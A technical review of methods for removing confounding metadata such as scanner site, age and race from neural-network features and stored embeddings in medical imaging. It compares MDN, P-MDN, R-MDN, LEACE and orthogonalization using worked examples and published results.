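| Causal direction | Source of the link between metadata and label | Predictions should be independent of metadata |
|---|---|---|
| The label shapes the input | A common cause or the selection of samples | Within each label |
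| The input shapes the label | A common cause | Across all samples |
| The input shapes the label | The selection of samples | Within each label |

The last row also requires the link to be "purely spurious", which means that, given the metadata and the part of the input that the metadata do not affect, the rest of the input provides no further information about the label.

Diagnosis from a scan usually belongs in the first row. The image depends on both the diseased tissue and the scanner, so under the rule, label-adjusted regression is preferable. Using a product review's text to predict how many readers will vote it helpful belongs in the second row, because readers vote after reading the text. Some medical labels are harder to place. For example, Zech and colleagues took their pneumonia labels from radiologists' reports on the same X-rays, so the image arguably influenced the label.

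Veitch and colleagues tested the rule on text with BERT, a pretrained language model, and penalized differences between the distributions of its predictions. In one experiment the label was the score a reviewer had given a product, which shapes the text of the review. They added a meaningless marker, correlated with the score, to the words "the" and "a". The best penalty of each kind reduced the share of predicted labels that changed when the marker was swapped, the within-label penalty to 1.4% and the marginal penalty to 2.8%. Strong marginal penalties badly damaged accuracy.

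On another review task in which the label shapes the text and sentiment is the metadata, a model trained with the marginal penalty was more sensitive to swapped adjectives than one trained with no penalty. The researchers also trained models on reviews in which sentiment and label agreed 30% of the time, then varied that share in the test data. Models trained with the matching penalty were the most robust to this change in both causal directions, but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data.

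The penalty compares whole distributions, while the regression compares only averages, so these experiments don't show how well the regression would work. Even full independence of the right kind is necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance, because a model can satisfy it and still change its output when a sample's metadata change.

### A label found at only one site

Suppose site A has only healthy people and site B only sick ones. The feature from the example is then 0 at A and 3 at B. A scanner effect of 2 and a disease effect of 1 fit these data perfectly, but so do 3 and 0, or 0 and 3. Plain residualization removes the whole difference of 3. In label-adjusted regression, the site and label columns are identical, so the matrix has no inverse and there is no unique answer. Software that adds a small regularization term still returns an answer, but it splits the 3 about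 equally between site and disease because their columns are identical.

Zhao and colleagues say that when two groups have completely different values of a confounder, no purely data-driven method can guarantee to remove the bias. Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the best invariant predictor also has the best worst-case performance as the link between metadata and label changes. Their result has a related limit, because one condition is that every metadata value in the data occurs with at least two labels.

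If only a few patients at each site have the less common label, the regression can be computed, but its estimates are unreliable. Nieto and colleagues kept some of these minority cases at every site so that the matrices could be inverted. In the sepsis task, they kept only one per site, so the estimate of the scanner effect depends heavily on those few patients. With two equally large sites, the variance of that estimate is 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be if site and label were unrelated, where ρ is the correlation between them. If 95% of patients at one site and 5% at the other have a positive label, the variance is about five times as large.

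One solution, which Nieto and colleagues mention, is to scan the same volunteers, or a standard test object, on every machine. This measures the scanner's effect without involving the disease, but it is expensive, and the measurements can go out of date as the equipment changes.

### Metadata that cause the disease

Scanner site affects the image but doesn't cause disease. Age changes the brain and also raises the risk of some diseases, and a disease can make the brain look older. Zhao and colleagues studied this last effect in 122 people with HIV and 223 healthy people, who were on average six years younger. HIV speeds up brain ageing, so age-related changes in the patients are partly a sign of the infection.

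Label-adjusted regression fits one age slope to both groups. If a feature falls by 1 unit a year in healthy people and by 2 in patients, the common slope lies between the two. Subtracting it removes too much ageing from the healthy group and some of the disease effect from the patients. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by training their second network only on the healthy group, so that it learned normal ageing. Balanced accuracy on an age-matched subset rose from 68.4% to 74.2%. A linear regression can do the same by estimating the age coefficient in healthy people and applying it to everyone, much as Sampaio and colleagues did with their tabulated brain measurements.

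Label-adjusted regression works less well when age itself causes the disease. Suppose older patients tend to have more advanced dementia, but the label records only whether a person has it. A feature that measures severity then rises with age among the patients, and the regression attributes part of that rise to age. Fitting the regression on people labeled healthy helps only if few of them have early, undiagnosed disease. The rule of Veitch and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because neither of their causal diagrams has an arrow directly from the metadata to the label.

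Whether to remove age depends on the model's purpose. A model used in the general population may need to reflect that an 80-year-old is more likely to have dementia than a 50-year-old.

### Covariate effects that differ by site

So far, each metadata variable has had one coefficient for the whole dataset. *Learning Beyond Site Bias for OOD Generalization in Brain Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the effect of a covariate, such as age or head motion, differs between sites. Its features are functional connections, which are correlations between the activity of two brain regions during a scan. The correction uses the same algebra as an MDN layer, but is applied to these measurements before they enter the network.

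Take one connection and one covariate q. At a given site, the connection is b_site + γ_site·q + s + noise, where s is the part unrelated to the covariate. A pooled correction subtracts b + γ·q, with the same b and γ at every site. Write D for the average among patients minus the average among healthy people at that site. The constants cancel and the noise averages out, which leaves the result that Wang and colleagues prove:

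D(corrected connection) = D(s) + (γ_site − γ)·D(q)

The last term is a false difference between patients and healthy people. It disappears if the site has the same slope as the pooled model, or if patients and healthy people at the site have the same average age. Suppose that at one site a connection strengthens by 0.006 per year of age, and patients are on average ten years older than healthy people. If the pooled slope is 0.002, the false difference is 0.04. For comparison, the ten strongest positive differences that Wang and colleagues found in autism data ranged from 0.047 to 0.076.

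Wang and colleagues therefore run a separate, outlier-resistant regression at each training site. The regression is label-adjusted: it includes the label, but they subtract only the site's constant and the covariate part. If their model is right, this removes the false difference, but it has to estimate each site's coefficients from fewer people (only 30 to 56 per site in the autism dataset). An MDN layer could do something similar with an extra metadata column for each combination of site and covariate, but it would need larger batches.

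A new site has no coefficients, so the method averages those from the training sites, giving more weight to sites whose corrections agree better with the others. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces the false difference but does not remove it, and that the new site's constant shift remains.

They tested the full system, called CORE, by leaving out one site at a time. The table compares it with the best of the 18 other methods they ran, chosen separately for each figure:

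| Task and dataset | People | Accuracy: best other method | Accuracy: CORE | AUC: best other method | AUC: CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism (ABIDE) | 435 | 60.9% | 64.8% | 0.638 | 0.657 |
| Depression, China (REST-meta-MDD) | 1,596 | 58.5% | 64.5% | 0.632 | 0.662 |
| Depression, Japan (SRPBS) | 968 | 85.2% | 87.3% | 0.906 | 0.924 |
| ADHD (ABCD) | 425 | 64.4% | 66.1% | 0.728 | 0.753 |

CORE's accuracy varied considerably between the left-out sites, with standard deviations of 5 to 11 percentage points. The Japanese results are also a weaker test of performance at new hospitals, because eight of the ten "sites" are two batches from each of four institutions. The system had therefore often trained on other patients from the institution it was tested on.

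The gains can't all come from the correction, because CORE also selects connections that differ consistently between patients and healthy people, uses changes during the scan and weights connections for each person. In a more direct test, which replaced the site-by-site correction with a pooled one and kept the other parts, performance fell on all four datasets. But in the Japanese data, patients and healthy people had the same average age overall, so differing age slopes probably don't explain the drop there. The site-by-site version also removes each training site's constant shift, which a single pooled constant can't do, and this may explain some of the benefit.

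These datasets also provide little evidence about what happens when sick patients cluster at one site. Exactly half the people at every site in the Japanese data were patients, and in the autism data the share ranged only from 39% to 56%.

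## Estimating the regression from small batches and changing data

An MDN layer computes new coefficients from every batch, and if the batch is small, they can be far from the values the full dataset would give. Two later versions of the layer, P-MDN and R-MDN, keep one set of coefficients and adjust it with each batch. The papers that introduced the three layers all tested them on the same kind of artificial image, for which one can calculate how accurate a model should be if it ignores the metadata.

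### A test with a known ceiling

Lu and colleagues generated 2,000 of the blurred-spot images described earlier, half in each of two groups, and trained a small network to tell the groups apart. The true cue is the brightness shared by two of the spots, and the metadata is the brightness of the third. Both values are equally likely to fall anywhere from 1 to 4 in group 1, and anywhere from 3 to 6 in group 2.

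A true cue below 3 can only belong to group 1, and one above 4 can only belong to group 2. Between 3 and 4 the groups are equally likely. A third of each group falls in that range, and a model that uses only the true cue has to guess there and gets half of those images wrong. Its best possible accuracy is

1 − 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6 ≈ 83.3%

A model that also uses the metadata has to guess only when both values lie between 3 and 4. Within a group the two values are independent, so this happens in one image out of nine:

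1 − 1/9 × 1/2 = 17/18 ≈ 94.4%

The uncorrected network of Lu and colleagues reached 94.1% accuracy on its training images, almost the maximum for a model that uses both cues. With batch normalization, it reached between 93.2% and 93.6%. Higher accuracy is worse here, because anything well above 83.3% must come from the metadata or from memorizing individual images.

An accuracy of 83.3% does not prove that a model ignores the metadata. The metadata have the same ranges as the true cue, so a model that used only the third spot would also score 83.3%. The accuracy therefore means little without dcor². A changed-link test would separate the two cases. If the third spot had the same range of brightness in both groups, a model that used only the true cue would still score 83.3%, while one that used only the third spot would fall to 50%.

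The 83.3% ceiling is also an average over all possible images. On one random set of 2,000 images, the best rule for the true cue would typically score within about 0.8 percentage points of the ceiling, so differences smaller than that carry little information.

Before MDN, Adeli, Zhao and colleagues (2019) used the same two ranges to test an adversarial method in *Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias*, but they gave the ceiling as 90%. Their method and two others reached close to 90% on the training images, and the researchers took this as a sign that the networks no longer relied on the metadata. However, the calculation above gives a ceiling of 83.3% for their images too. By that figure, the networks trained with all three methods were still using some of the metadata or had memorized some images.

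The metadata and the label have a correlation of about 0.76 in this test, so plain residualization would leave only 43% of the difference in the true cue between the groups. All three layers use label-adjusted regression here, and dcor² is measured within each group.

### MDN at three batch sizes

Lu and colleagues trained each network 100 times at three batch sizes. The table gives the averages for the version with MDN after the convolutional layers and the first fully connected layer.

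| Batch size | Accuracy: uncorrected | Accuracy: MDN | dcor²: uncorrected | dcor²: MDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 94.1% | 89.5% | 0.399 | 0.181 |
| 1,000 | 94.1% | 82.8% | 0.464 | 0.017 |
| 2,000 | 94.1% | 83.4% | 0.479 | 0.003 |

The best result comes from a batch of 2,000, which is the whole dataset. At that size the batch formula is ordinary least squares, so the result confirms that the regression works but does not test the batch approximation. The batch of 1,000, which is half the data, does test it. With batches of 200, MDN removed less than half of the excess accuracy. When Lu and colleagues put MDN only after the fully connected layer, accuracy was 90.7% with batches of 200, 86.7% with 1,000 and 82.4% with 2,000.

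Batches of 1,000 are rarely possible with medical scans. Vento and colleagues could fit at most 240 brain scans into a batch, and Shah and colleagues at most 128, even after shrinking every scan to 64 × 64 × 64 points.

### P-MDN: learning the coefficients by gradient descent

Vento and colleagues start from the nested optimization that an MDN layer creates. The outer problem is to minimize the prediction loss L(f(W) − Xβ) over the network's weights W, where f(W) denotes the feature values those weights produce. The inner problem is to minimize the sum of the squared residuals, ‖f(W) − Xβ‖², over β. MDN solves the inner problem from scratch in each batch.

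P-MDN replaces the inner problem with a penalty:

minimize over β and W: L(f(W) − Xβ) + γ‖f(W) − Xβ‖²

The penalty has weight γ. Because β is now a trainable parameter, gradient descent can improve it a little with every batch, and over time the estimate is based on all the training samples.

Taken literally, this formula would do harm, because the penalty is small when the metadata predict the features well. That is the right goal for β, which should capture as much of the metadata's effect as possible, but the wrong one for W. In the earlier example, the six scans have features 1, 2, 3 at one site and 5, 6, 7 at the other. With a column of ones in the regression, the squared residuals add up to 4. If the network changed its weights so that the features became 2, 2, 2 and 6, 6, 6, the sum would fall to 0. The feature would then contain only the site, and the next layer would receive only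 zeros. The prediction loss would work against this outcome, but the penalty would still be lower for features that the metadata predict well.

The training procedure avoids the problem by updating β and W in turn:

1. Hold W fixed and change β by one gradient step that reduces the squared residuals.
2. Hold β fixed at its new value and change W by one gradient step that reduces the prediction loss.

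The penalty never affects the weights. The procedure updates β and W using separate parts of the combined formula, so strictly speaking it doesn't minimize the formula as a whole.

With a step size of α, the first step is

β_new = β + 2αXᵀ(f − Xβ)

With the six scans coded −1 and +1 and no column of ones, least squares gives β = 2. Gradient descent starting from 0 with α = 0.05 reaches 1.2, then 1.68, then 1.87, removing 60% of the remaining error at each step. If α were above 1/6, each step would overshoot by more than the last, and β would never converge.

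A bad batch distorts P-MDN's coefficient less than MDN's. When a batch holds only the scans with features 6 and 7, MDN's β jumps from 2 to 6.5, while P-MDN's β, with the same α, moves from 2 to 2.9. P-MDN also largely avoids MDN's mismatch between training and test coefficients.

β can lag behind the changing features, and until it catches up, the network can use the metadata effects that remain. A larger α shortens the lag but makes β more sensitive to each batch.

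On the artificial images, Vento and colleagues found that P-MDN gave consistent accuracy and dcor² with batches from 200 to 2,000, including the size at which MDN had done badly. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because they copied the MDN results from Lu and colleagues and added a normalization layer before each P-MDN layer to stabilize its inputs. The added layer may account for part of the improvement.

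### R-MDN: updating the exact solution

Shah and colleagues built R-MDN on recursive least squares, an algorithm from the 1960s that engineers use in adaptive filters and control systems. It computes the exact updated least-squares solution as each new sample arrives, whereas gradient descent approaches the solution in small steps.

The layer stores β and the matrix C = (XᵀX)⁻¹ for the samples so far. Suppose a new sample has the feature value v, and write x for its metadata, label and constant as a column of numbers. The update is:

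1. Compute the error of the current prediction: e = v − xᵀβ.
2. Compute the gain: k = Cx / (1 + xᵀCx).
3. Correct the coefficients: β_new = β + ke.
4. Correct the matrix: C_new = C − kxᵀC.

The fourth line is the Sherman–Morrison formula, which gives the inverse of XᵀX + xxᵀ from the inverse of XᵀX without a new matrix inversion:

(XᵀX + xxᵀ)⁻¹ = C − Cxxᵀ C / (1 + xᵀCx)

The third line follows from it. Least squares on all the samples, old and new, gives β_new = C_new(Xᵀf + xv). Some algebra shows that C_new x equals k, so the term with v is kv. The other term is (C − kxᵀC)Xᵀf, which equals β − kxᵀβ because β = CXᵀf. Their sum is β + k(v − xᵀβ), which is β + ke.

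In the six-scan example, the first four scans, with values 1, 2, 3 and 5, give β = −0.25 and C = 1/4. The fifth scan has value 6 and site code +1. Its error is 6.25 and its gain is 1/5, so β rises by 1.25, from −0.25 to 1. The sixth scan has value 7, error 6 and gain 1/6, so β rises to 2, which exactly matches the full regression. The gain shrinks as samples accumulate because each new sample is a smaller share of the total.

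Shah and colleagues set the starting value of C to a number ε times the identity matrix. They describe ε as small but try values of 10, 100 and 1,000. Large values are the right choice because the starting matrix acts like a penalty of 1/ε that pulls the coefficients towards zero. After six scans, an ε of 10 gives β = 1.97, while an ε of 0.01 would give 0.11. In their simulation, the estimates quickly approached ordinary least squares at all three values they tried.

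The exactness depends on the features staying the same, but a network's features change throughout training. C is unaffected because it involves only the metadata. But β also depends on Xᵀf, which adds up feature values from every earlier version of the network. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot recompute this sum, so they use the old one as an estimate, which they found reliable in practice. If the gain kept shrinking, the layer would give outdated features as much weight as current ones and respond more and more slowly to changes.

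Their regularizer may help with this. At each update they add λI, a small multiple of the identity matrix, to steady the estimates and avoid inverting a singular matrix. It isn't clear which matrix they add it to, because they use the same letter for XᵀX in one passage and for its inverse in another. If they add it to XᵀX, it would pull β slightly towards zero, but the value in their synthetic test, 0.0001, would hardly matter next to sums over thousands of samples. If they add it to C, it would stop the gain from shrinking to zero. With one column of site codes and one sample per update, a λ of 0.0001 would hold the gain near 0.01, so β would mostly reflect the last few hundred samples. Shah and colleagues found that larger values of λ removed more of the metadata without much effect on accuracy. They attribute this to more stable updates, but it could also be because the regularizer helped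 the layer forget old features.

### Computing cost

R-MDN can also process a whole batch at once, using an extension of the Sherman–Morrison formula. For a batch with metadata rows Z, the matrix update becomes

C_new = C − CZᵀ(I + ZCZᵀ)⁻¹ZC

The matrix in brackets has as many rows as the batch has samples. Shah and colleagues count the arithmetic operations for batches of *B* samples, *p* regression columns and *h* features, up to constant factors:

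| Layer | Once, before training | For each batch | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDN | Np² + p³ | p²h + Bph | p² + ph |
| R-MDN | none | B³ + B²p + Bp² + Bph | p² + ph |

P-MDN stores only the *ph* coefficients. Shah and colleagues don't count its operations but say the total depends on how many steps the optimization needs. One gradient step on β takes roughly *Bph* operations.

With three columns (metadata, label and constant) and 84 features, the terms B³ and Bph are both about 4,000 at a batch size of 16. At 128, B³ is 2.1 million and Bph is 32,000. At 1,024, B³ exceeds one billion. The difference matters less after a convolutional layer with 18,432 outputs, where Bph is 7 million at a batch size of 128, more than B³.

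Most of the extra computation is avoidable when there are few metadata columns. The layer could store XᵀX itself, add ZᵀZ for each batch and invert the resulting 3 × 3 matrix. This gives the same C in about Bp² + p³ operations, or roughly 1,200 for a batch of 128. The batch formula saves work only when the batch has fewer samples than the regression has columns.

### Transformers and data that arrive in stages

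Vento and colleagues list recurrent networks and some transformers among the architectures that MDN does not suit. Shah and colleagues argue that a vision transformer processes the examples in a batch in parallel, so MDN would need an extra step to combine them, while R-MDN can work on one example at a time. But that step is only a sum over the batch, and the batch form of R-MDN combines the examples too, so this is not a strong reason to prefer R-MDN. A better reason to prefer R-MDN or P-MDN in a large transformer is that memory limits may force small batches, and neither layer estimates its coefficients from the current batch alone.

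The case for R-MDN is stronger when data arrive over time, as in a study that scans new patients every year. MDN has to compute (XᵀX)⁻¹ from the metadata of all training samples before it starts. R-MDN needs only its current β and C, which it can update with this year's scans after the hospital has deleted last year's. The computation per update doesn't grow with the number of earlier samples. P-MDN can also continue from its current β, but needs enough gradient steps to adapt to each new stage.

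None of this lets the layer keep separate coefficients for each stage. If a new scanner changes the effect of age on a feature, plain recursive least squares gives an average of the old and new slopes, weighted by the number of samples, which may fit neither stage.

### The three layers compared

Shah and colleagues ran all three layers on 2,048 artificial images of the same kind, with 100 runs for each setting. The next table shows how far the average accuracy was from the 83.3% ceiling, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals, but not whether it was above or below.

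| Batch size | Uncorrected | MDN | P-MDN | R-MDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.49 ± 0.04 | 8.13 ± 1.20 | 4.65 ± 0.45 | 0.28 ± 0.41 |
| 16 | 10.49 ± 0.03 | 4.93 ± 0.42 | 3.49 ± 0.37 | 0.04 ± 0.21 |
| 64 | 10.50 ± 0.02 | 3.21 ± 0.53 | 1.85 ± 1.15 | 0.13 ± 0.09 |
| 256 | 10.52 ± 0.02 | 0.52 ± 0.34 | 0.23 ± 1.36 | 1.19 ± 0.22 |
| 1,024 | 10.55 ± 0.03 | 0.95 ± 0.34 | 1.58 ± 1.98 | 0.19 ± 0.30 |

The values of dcor² for group 1 and group 2 were:

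| Batch size | Uncorrected | MDN | P-MDN | R-MDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.408 / 0.388 | 0.977 / 0.999 | 0.042 / 0.060 | 0.019 / 0.005 |
| 16 | 0.420 / 0.397 | 0.142 / 0.046 | 0.022 / 0.013 | 0.014 / 0.001 |
| 64 | 0.421 / 0.394 | 0.086 / 0.024 | 0.050 / 0.015 | 0.006 / 0.000 |
| 256 | 0.416 / 0.391 | 0.014 / 0.000 | 0.048 / 0.027 | 0.013 / 0.001 |
| 1,024 | 0.310 / 0.281 | 0.003 / 0.000 | 0.098 / 0.091 | 0.015 / 0.008 |

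R-MDN is clearly the best of the three with batches of 64 or fewer. It also lowered dcor² faster during training, especially with small batches. But Shah and colleagues overstate the results when they write that it consistently reaches the optimal accuracy and a lower dcor² at every batch size. At 256, its average accuracy was further from the ceiling than either other layer's, and its dcor² was about the same as MDN's. At 1,024, MDN had the lowest dcor². The accuracy gaps at these two sizes are small, and the exact ceiling for one set of 2,048 images is uncertain by almost a point. The results give little reason to replace MDN with R-MDN for large batches.

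At a batch size of 2, MDN did worse than no correction, and its features depended almost entirely on the metadata. The likely cause is that subtracting a badly estimated correction can add metadata to the features. If a feature f is unrelated to the metadata x but a tiny batch produces a coefficient of 50, the layer outputs f − 50x, which is mostly metadata. Any two distinct samples give a dcor² of 1, but that cannot explain MDN's result, because the other methods would have scored 1 as well.

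The results for MDN also disagree with the earlier ones. Lu and colleagues reported 89.5% accuracy and a dcor² of 0.181 with batches of 200 from 2,000 images. Shah and colleagues used batches of 256 from 2,048 and found that MDN came within about half a point of the ceiling, with a dcor² of at most 0.014. The networks had the same basic design, and the slightly larger batch is unlikely to explain so big a difference. Training details such as the learning rate may matter as much as batch size, and there is probably no fixed batch size at which MDN starts to work.

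The number of weight updates also varied with batch size in this comparison. Shah and colleagues trained every network for 100 passes through the data, which means 102,400 updates with batches of 2 but only 200 with batches of 1,024. Even the uncorrected network had a lower dcor² at 1,024, perhaps because it had fewer updates in which to learn the shortcut. P-MDN, which needs many steps to fit its coefficients, had its highest dcor² at that batch size.

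### Is P-MDN hard to tune?

Vento and colleagues say their implementation does not depend on the penalty weight γ, but Shah and colleagues say that γ becomes "very difficult to tune" and that the results vary widely between runs.

Both statements can be partly right. In the alternating procedure, γ could only rescale the gradient for β, which the step size α already does. The code can therefore omit γ, but someone still has to choose how fast β learns compared with the rest of the network. β lags behind the features if it learns too slowly and becomes erratic if it learns too fast.

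P-MDN's results varied widely between runs. At a batch size of 256, the interval of ± 1.36 points for the mean of 100 runs implies that single runs had a standard deviation of about 7 points, and at 1,024 it was about 10. The corresponding figures for R-MDN are about 1.1 and 1.5. P-MDN's average at 256 was only 0.23 points from the ceiling, but a single run could easily have been several points away. This is evidence of sensitivity to the random starting weights, not to γ. It also doesn't directly contradict Vento and colleagues on batch size, because they tested no batch size below 200 on these images, and Shah and colleagues found the largest deviations at 2 and 16.

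## Correcting the features of an already trained network

MDN and its successors correct features while a network trains. But many researchers now start from a large pretrained network, often called a foundation model. They run their scans through it once, store the embeddings and train a small classifier on them. Retraining the large network may be too expensive, or impossible if its owner releases only embeddings. Any correction then has to be applied to the stored embeddings.

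### Subtraction and deletion

Researchers can correct stored embeddings in two ways, which are easy to confuse because both are projections. *Subtraction*, or residualization, removes the part of each sample's features that its metadata predict. *Deletion* removes entire directions of feature space (weighted combinations of features) that carry information about the metadata. Subtraction requires metadata for every new sample, whereas deletion requires them only for the samples used to find the directions.

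E is the table of embeddings, with one row per sample and one column per feature. Apart from constants, subtraction computes (I − P)E, where the matrix P depends on the metadata and combines samples. Deletion computes E(I − D), where the matrix D combines features and stays the same for every later sample.

The table uses the six scans from before, whose first feature has values 1, 2, 3 at one site and 5, 6, 7 at the other, and adds a second feature that averages 5 at both sites. The last three columns show the first feature after three corrections, all of which keep its overall average of 4 and leave the second feature unchanged. LEACE is a gentler form of deletion, explained below.

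| Site | First feature | Second feature | Subtraction | Simple deletion | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| A | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| A | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

All three corrections make the site averages equal. Subtraction keeps the differences between scans from the same site, while simple deletion loses them. But subtraction can't be used on a new scan with no record of its site. For a scan with the values 7 and 5, subtraction would give 9 if the scan came from site A and 5 if it came from site B. Both forms of deletion give 4 whichever site it came from.

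### Subtracting age, sex and race from chest X-ray embeddings

Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023), in *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, regressed age, sex and race out of the embeddings of chest X-rays from two American datasets, MIMIC and CheXpert. The embeddings came from three kinds of pretrained network: Google's chest X-ray foundation model, CheSS, which was trained on 4.8 million unlabeled X-rays from South Korea, and an ordinary disease classifier.

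They compute the projection with a QR decomposition, which writes the metadata table as X = QR. The columns of Q have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and R is triangular. If Q₁ holds the columns of Q that span the same space as the metadata, then P = Q₁Q₁ᵀ and the corrected embeddings are

Ẽ = (I − Q₁Q₁ᵀ)E

This gives the same residual as before without inverting XᵀX. In the six-scan example, the column of site codes (−1 and +1) has length √6, so Q₁ is that column divided by √6. Q₁ᵀf is 12/√6, and Q₁Q₁ᵀf is −2 at site A and +2 at site B, as in the original calculation.

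Weber and colleagues build a new projection for the test data from the test patients' own age, sex and race, instead of reusing stored coefficients. The method therefore needs a group of patients. With only one, there are at least as many metadata columns as samples, so every residual is 0, and every patient tested alone would get the same prediction.

When Weber and colleagues write that the method works "by construction" even for one patient, they mean only that a later check would find no metadata effect. They warn that estimates from small groups are unreliable and mention a rule of thumb of ten samples per metadata variable. Storing the coefficients from training, as MDN does, would make it possible to correct a single patient's features. For patients without metadata, Weber and colleagues suggest correcting the downstream classifier's weights instead, using training data with known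 metadata.

### Which of the results are evidence

Weber and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the embeddings to predict 14 labels, such as pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). They then regressed the model's scores on age, sex and race. Before the correction, with Google's embeddings, the predicted odds of pleural effusion rose by about 50% for every ten years of age, and were half as high for a Black patient as for a white patient of the same age and sex. After the correction, every coefficient was 0 and every p-value was 1.

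Those zeros follow from the algebra. The score is a weighted sum of corrected features, Ẽw, plus a constant, where w holds the classifier's weights. Regressing the weighted sum on the metadata gives

(XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀẼw = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ(I − P)Ew = 0

because XᵀP = Xᵀ. The weights drop out, so a classifier with random weights would have passed the same check. It works on the test data too, because Weber and colleagues fitted the test projection to the same patients on whom they ran the check. The zeros confirm that the software did the subtraction correctly, but they say nothing about whether the classifier is better.

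The other results are more informative, though not equally so. Each cell gives the value before and after correction.

| Data and network | Predicting sex (AUC) | Predicting the 14 labels (average AUC) | Pleural effusions detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC, Google | 0.979 → 0.507 | 0.789 → 0.778 | 61% → 49% |
| MIMIC, CheSS | 0.945 → 0.482 | 0.695 → 0.696 | 51% → 32% |
| MIMIC, disease classifier | 0.832 → 0.456 | 0.679 → 0.678 | 51% → 30% |
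| CheXpert, CheSS | 0.946 → 0.499 | 0.710 → 0.723 | 62% → 61% |
| CheXpert, disease classifier | 0.868 → 0.496 | 0.720 → 0.721 | 69% → 67% |

The subtraction also nearly guarantees the fall in sex prediction, because Weber and colleagues used a linear classifier. After the subtraction, men and women have the same average embedding in both the training and the test data, so the best linear classifier on the training data gives everyone the same score. On the CheXpert data, the corrected classifier put every patient in the same class. A nonlinear classifier might still have found traces of sex.

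The effect on disease classification had to be measured, because the algebra does not determine it. The average AUC changed by between −1.39% and +1.83% of its original value, so the correction did little harm to the ranking of patients. However, the classifier detected a much smaller share of pleural effusions on MIMIC, because fewer patients scored above the cut-off. A lower cut-off could recover most of these cases, since the ranking barely changed, but a hospital that kept the old one would miss more effusions.

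Weber and colleagues also compared the AUC within subgroups to the overall AUC. For pleural effusion with the CheSS embeddings on MIMIC, one subgroup's gap shrank from −12.54% to −7.76%. Most gaps shrank but did not disappear. The MIMIC test set had only 257 patients, 45 of them Black and 7 Asian, so a single gap may depend on a few people.

In each dataset, the training and test patients came from the same source, so the experiment did not test what happens when the link between the metadata and the label changes. The regression also did not include the label as a covariate, so if patients with effusions are older on average, regressing out age also removed part of the disease signal.

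### Finding directions to delete

Iterative null-space projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues proposed in 2020, finds the directions by trial:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the metadata, such as the site, from the embeddings.
2. Delete the directions that the classifier uses, so that it gives every sample the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until the classifier does little better than chance.

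The repetition is necessary because the first classifier may not use every direction in which the sites differ. Each round removes at least one more dimension, along with any useful information in it.

In *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure), Belrose and colleagues (2023) replaced the loop with a formula. They proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess at predicting site if and only if the average embedding is the same at every site. Equal averages are sufficient because, under the usual convex loss functions, a linear classifier's average loss over a site's scans is at least its loss on that site's average embedding. If all sites share the same average, the classifier therefore can't do better than one that gives every scan the same answer. Equal averages also mean that every feature has zero covariance with site, which is what subtraction achieves.

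For a sample with embedding x, LEACE computes

r(x) = x − W⁻¹ΠW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average embedding. W *whitens* the embeddings, meaning it removes the correlations between features and gives every direction the same variance. Π keeps only the directions in which the whitened site averages differ, and with k sites there are at most k − 1 of these. W⁻¹ undoes the whitening. Among all linear maps that make the site averages equal, including those that add a constant, LEACE changes the embeddings least in mean squared distance.

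The whitening explains the last column of the six-scan table. LEACE replaces the first feature with its value predicted from the second. The slope of that prediction is 0.5, so a scan whose second feature is 6, one above average, gets 4 + 0.5 = 4.5. This recovers some of the variation between scans that is lost when the first feature is simply deleted.

Belrose and colleagues also derived the smallest possible edit when every sample's metadata are known. The edited features are the ordinary regression residuals plus a constant, so subtraction changes the features least whenever the metadata are available. In the example, the mean squared change is 4 for subtraction, 4.5 for LEACE and about 4.7 for simple deletion.

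The gap can be much larger, because deletion removes a direction even if it is only weakly linked to the metadata. If the two sites differed by 0.1 on the first feature instead of 4, subtraction would move each scan by only 0.05, but both forms of deletion would still overwrite the whole feature. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) gives an extreme example in which the information to be erased has as many dimensions as the embedding, so LEACE has to delete the whole embedding even though some of the correlations are small.

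### Deletion when the metadata and the label go together

LEACE's guarantee covers only the data used to fit it. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), which applies LEACE to chest X-ray embeddings, also states this limit. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) compared results on fitting data and new data, using photographs of faces. After LEACE, a linear classifier for the erased attribute had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data. The guarantee ensures that result, so only the AUC on new photographs is evidence that the deletion works. That AUC averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the network that produced the embeddings.

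He and colleagues then tested LEACE on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The label was pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the information to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat it. A tube was visible in 39% of the images with a pneumothorax and in 1% of the others. Because most patients with a tube have a pneumothorax, the condition accounts for part of the difference between their average embedding and that of other patients, and LEACE deletes that part too.

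They also built a version that deletes only the information that reveals the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. This version is the counterpart of label-adjusted regression. You need the diagnosis to fit it, but not to apply it to new patients. The table gives the AUC of a linear classifier for pneumothorax.

| Test images compared | Uncorrected | LEACE | Within-diagnosis version |
|---|---|---|---|
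| All | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Only those without a tube | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |

Part of the drop from 0.907 could be desirable, because a classifier that uses the tube as a shortcut should lose that advantage. But LEACE also lowered the AUC among images without a tube, where the shortcut can't help, so it removed real signs of disease too. The within-diagnosis version removed fewer of them. A small neural network lost much less than the linear classifier. Its AUC fell from 0.918 to 0.897 with LEACE, because it could use nonlinear traces of the disease that LEACE leaves in place.

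He and colleagues also tried Weber and colleagues' orthogonalization on these images. It made the tube easier for a neural network to detect among patients with the same diagnosis. Testing the whole group with linear classifiers would have missed this effect.

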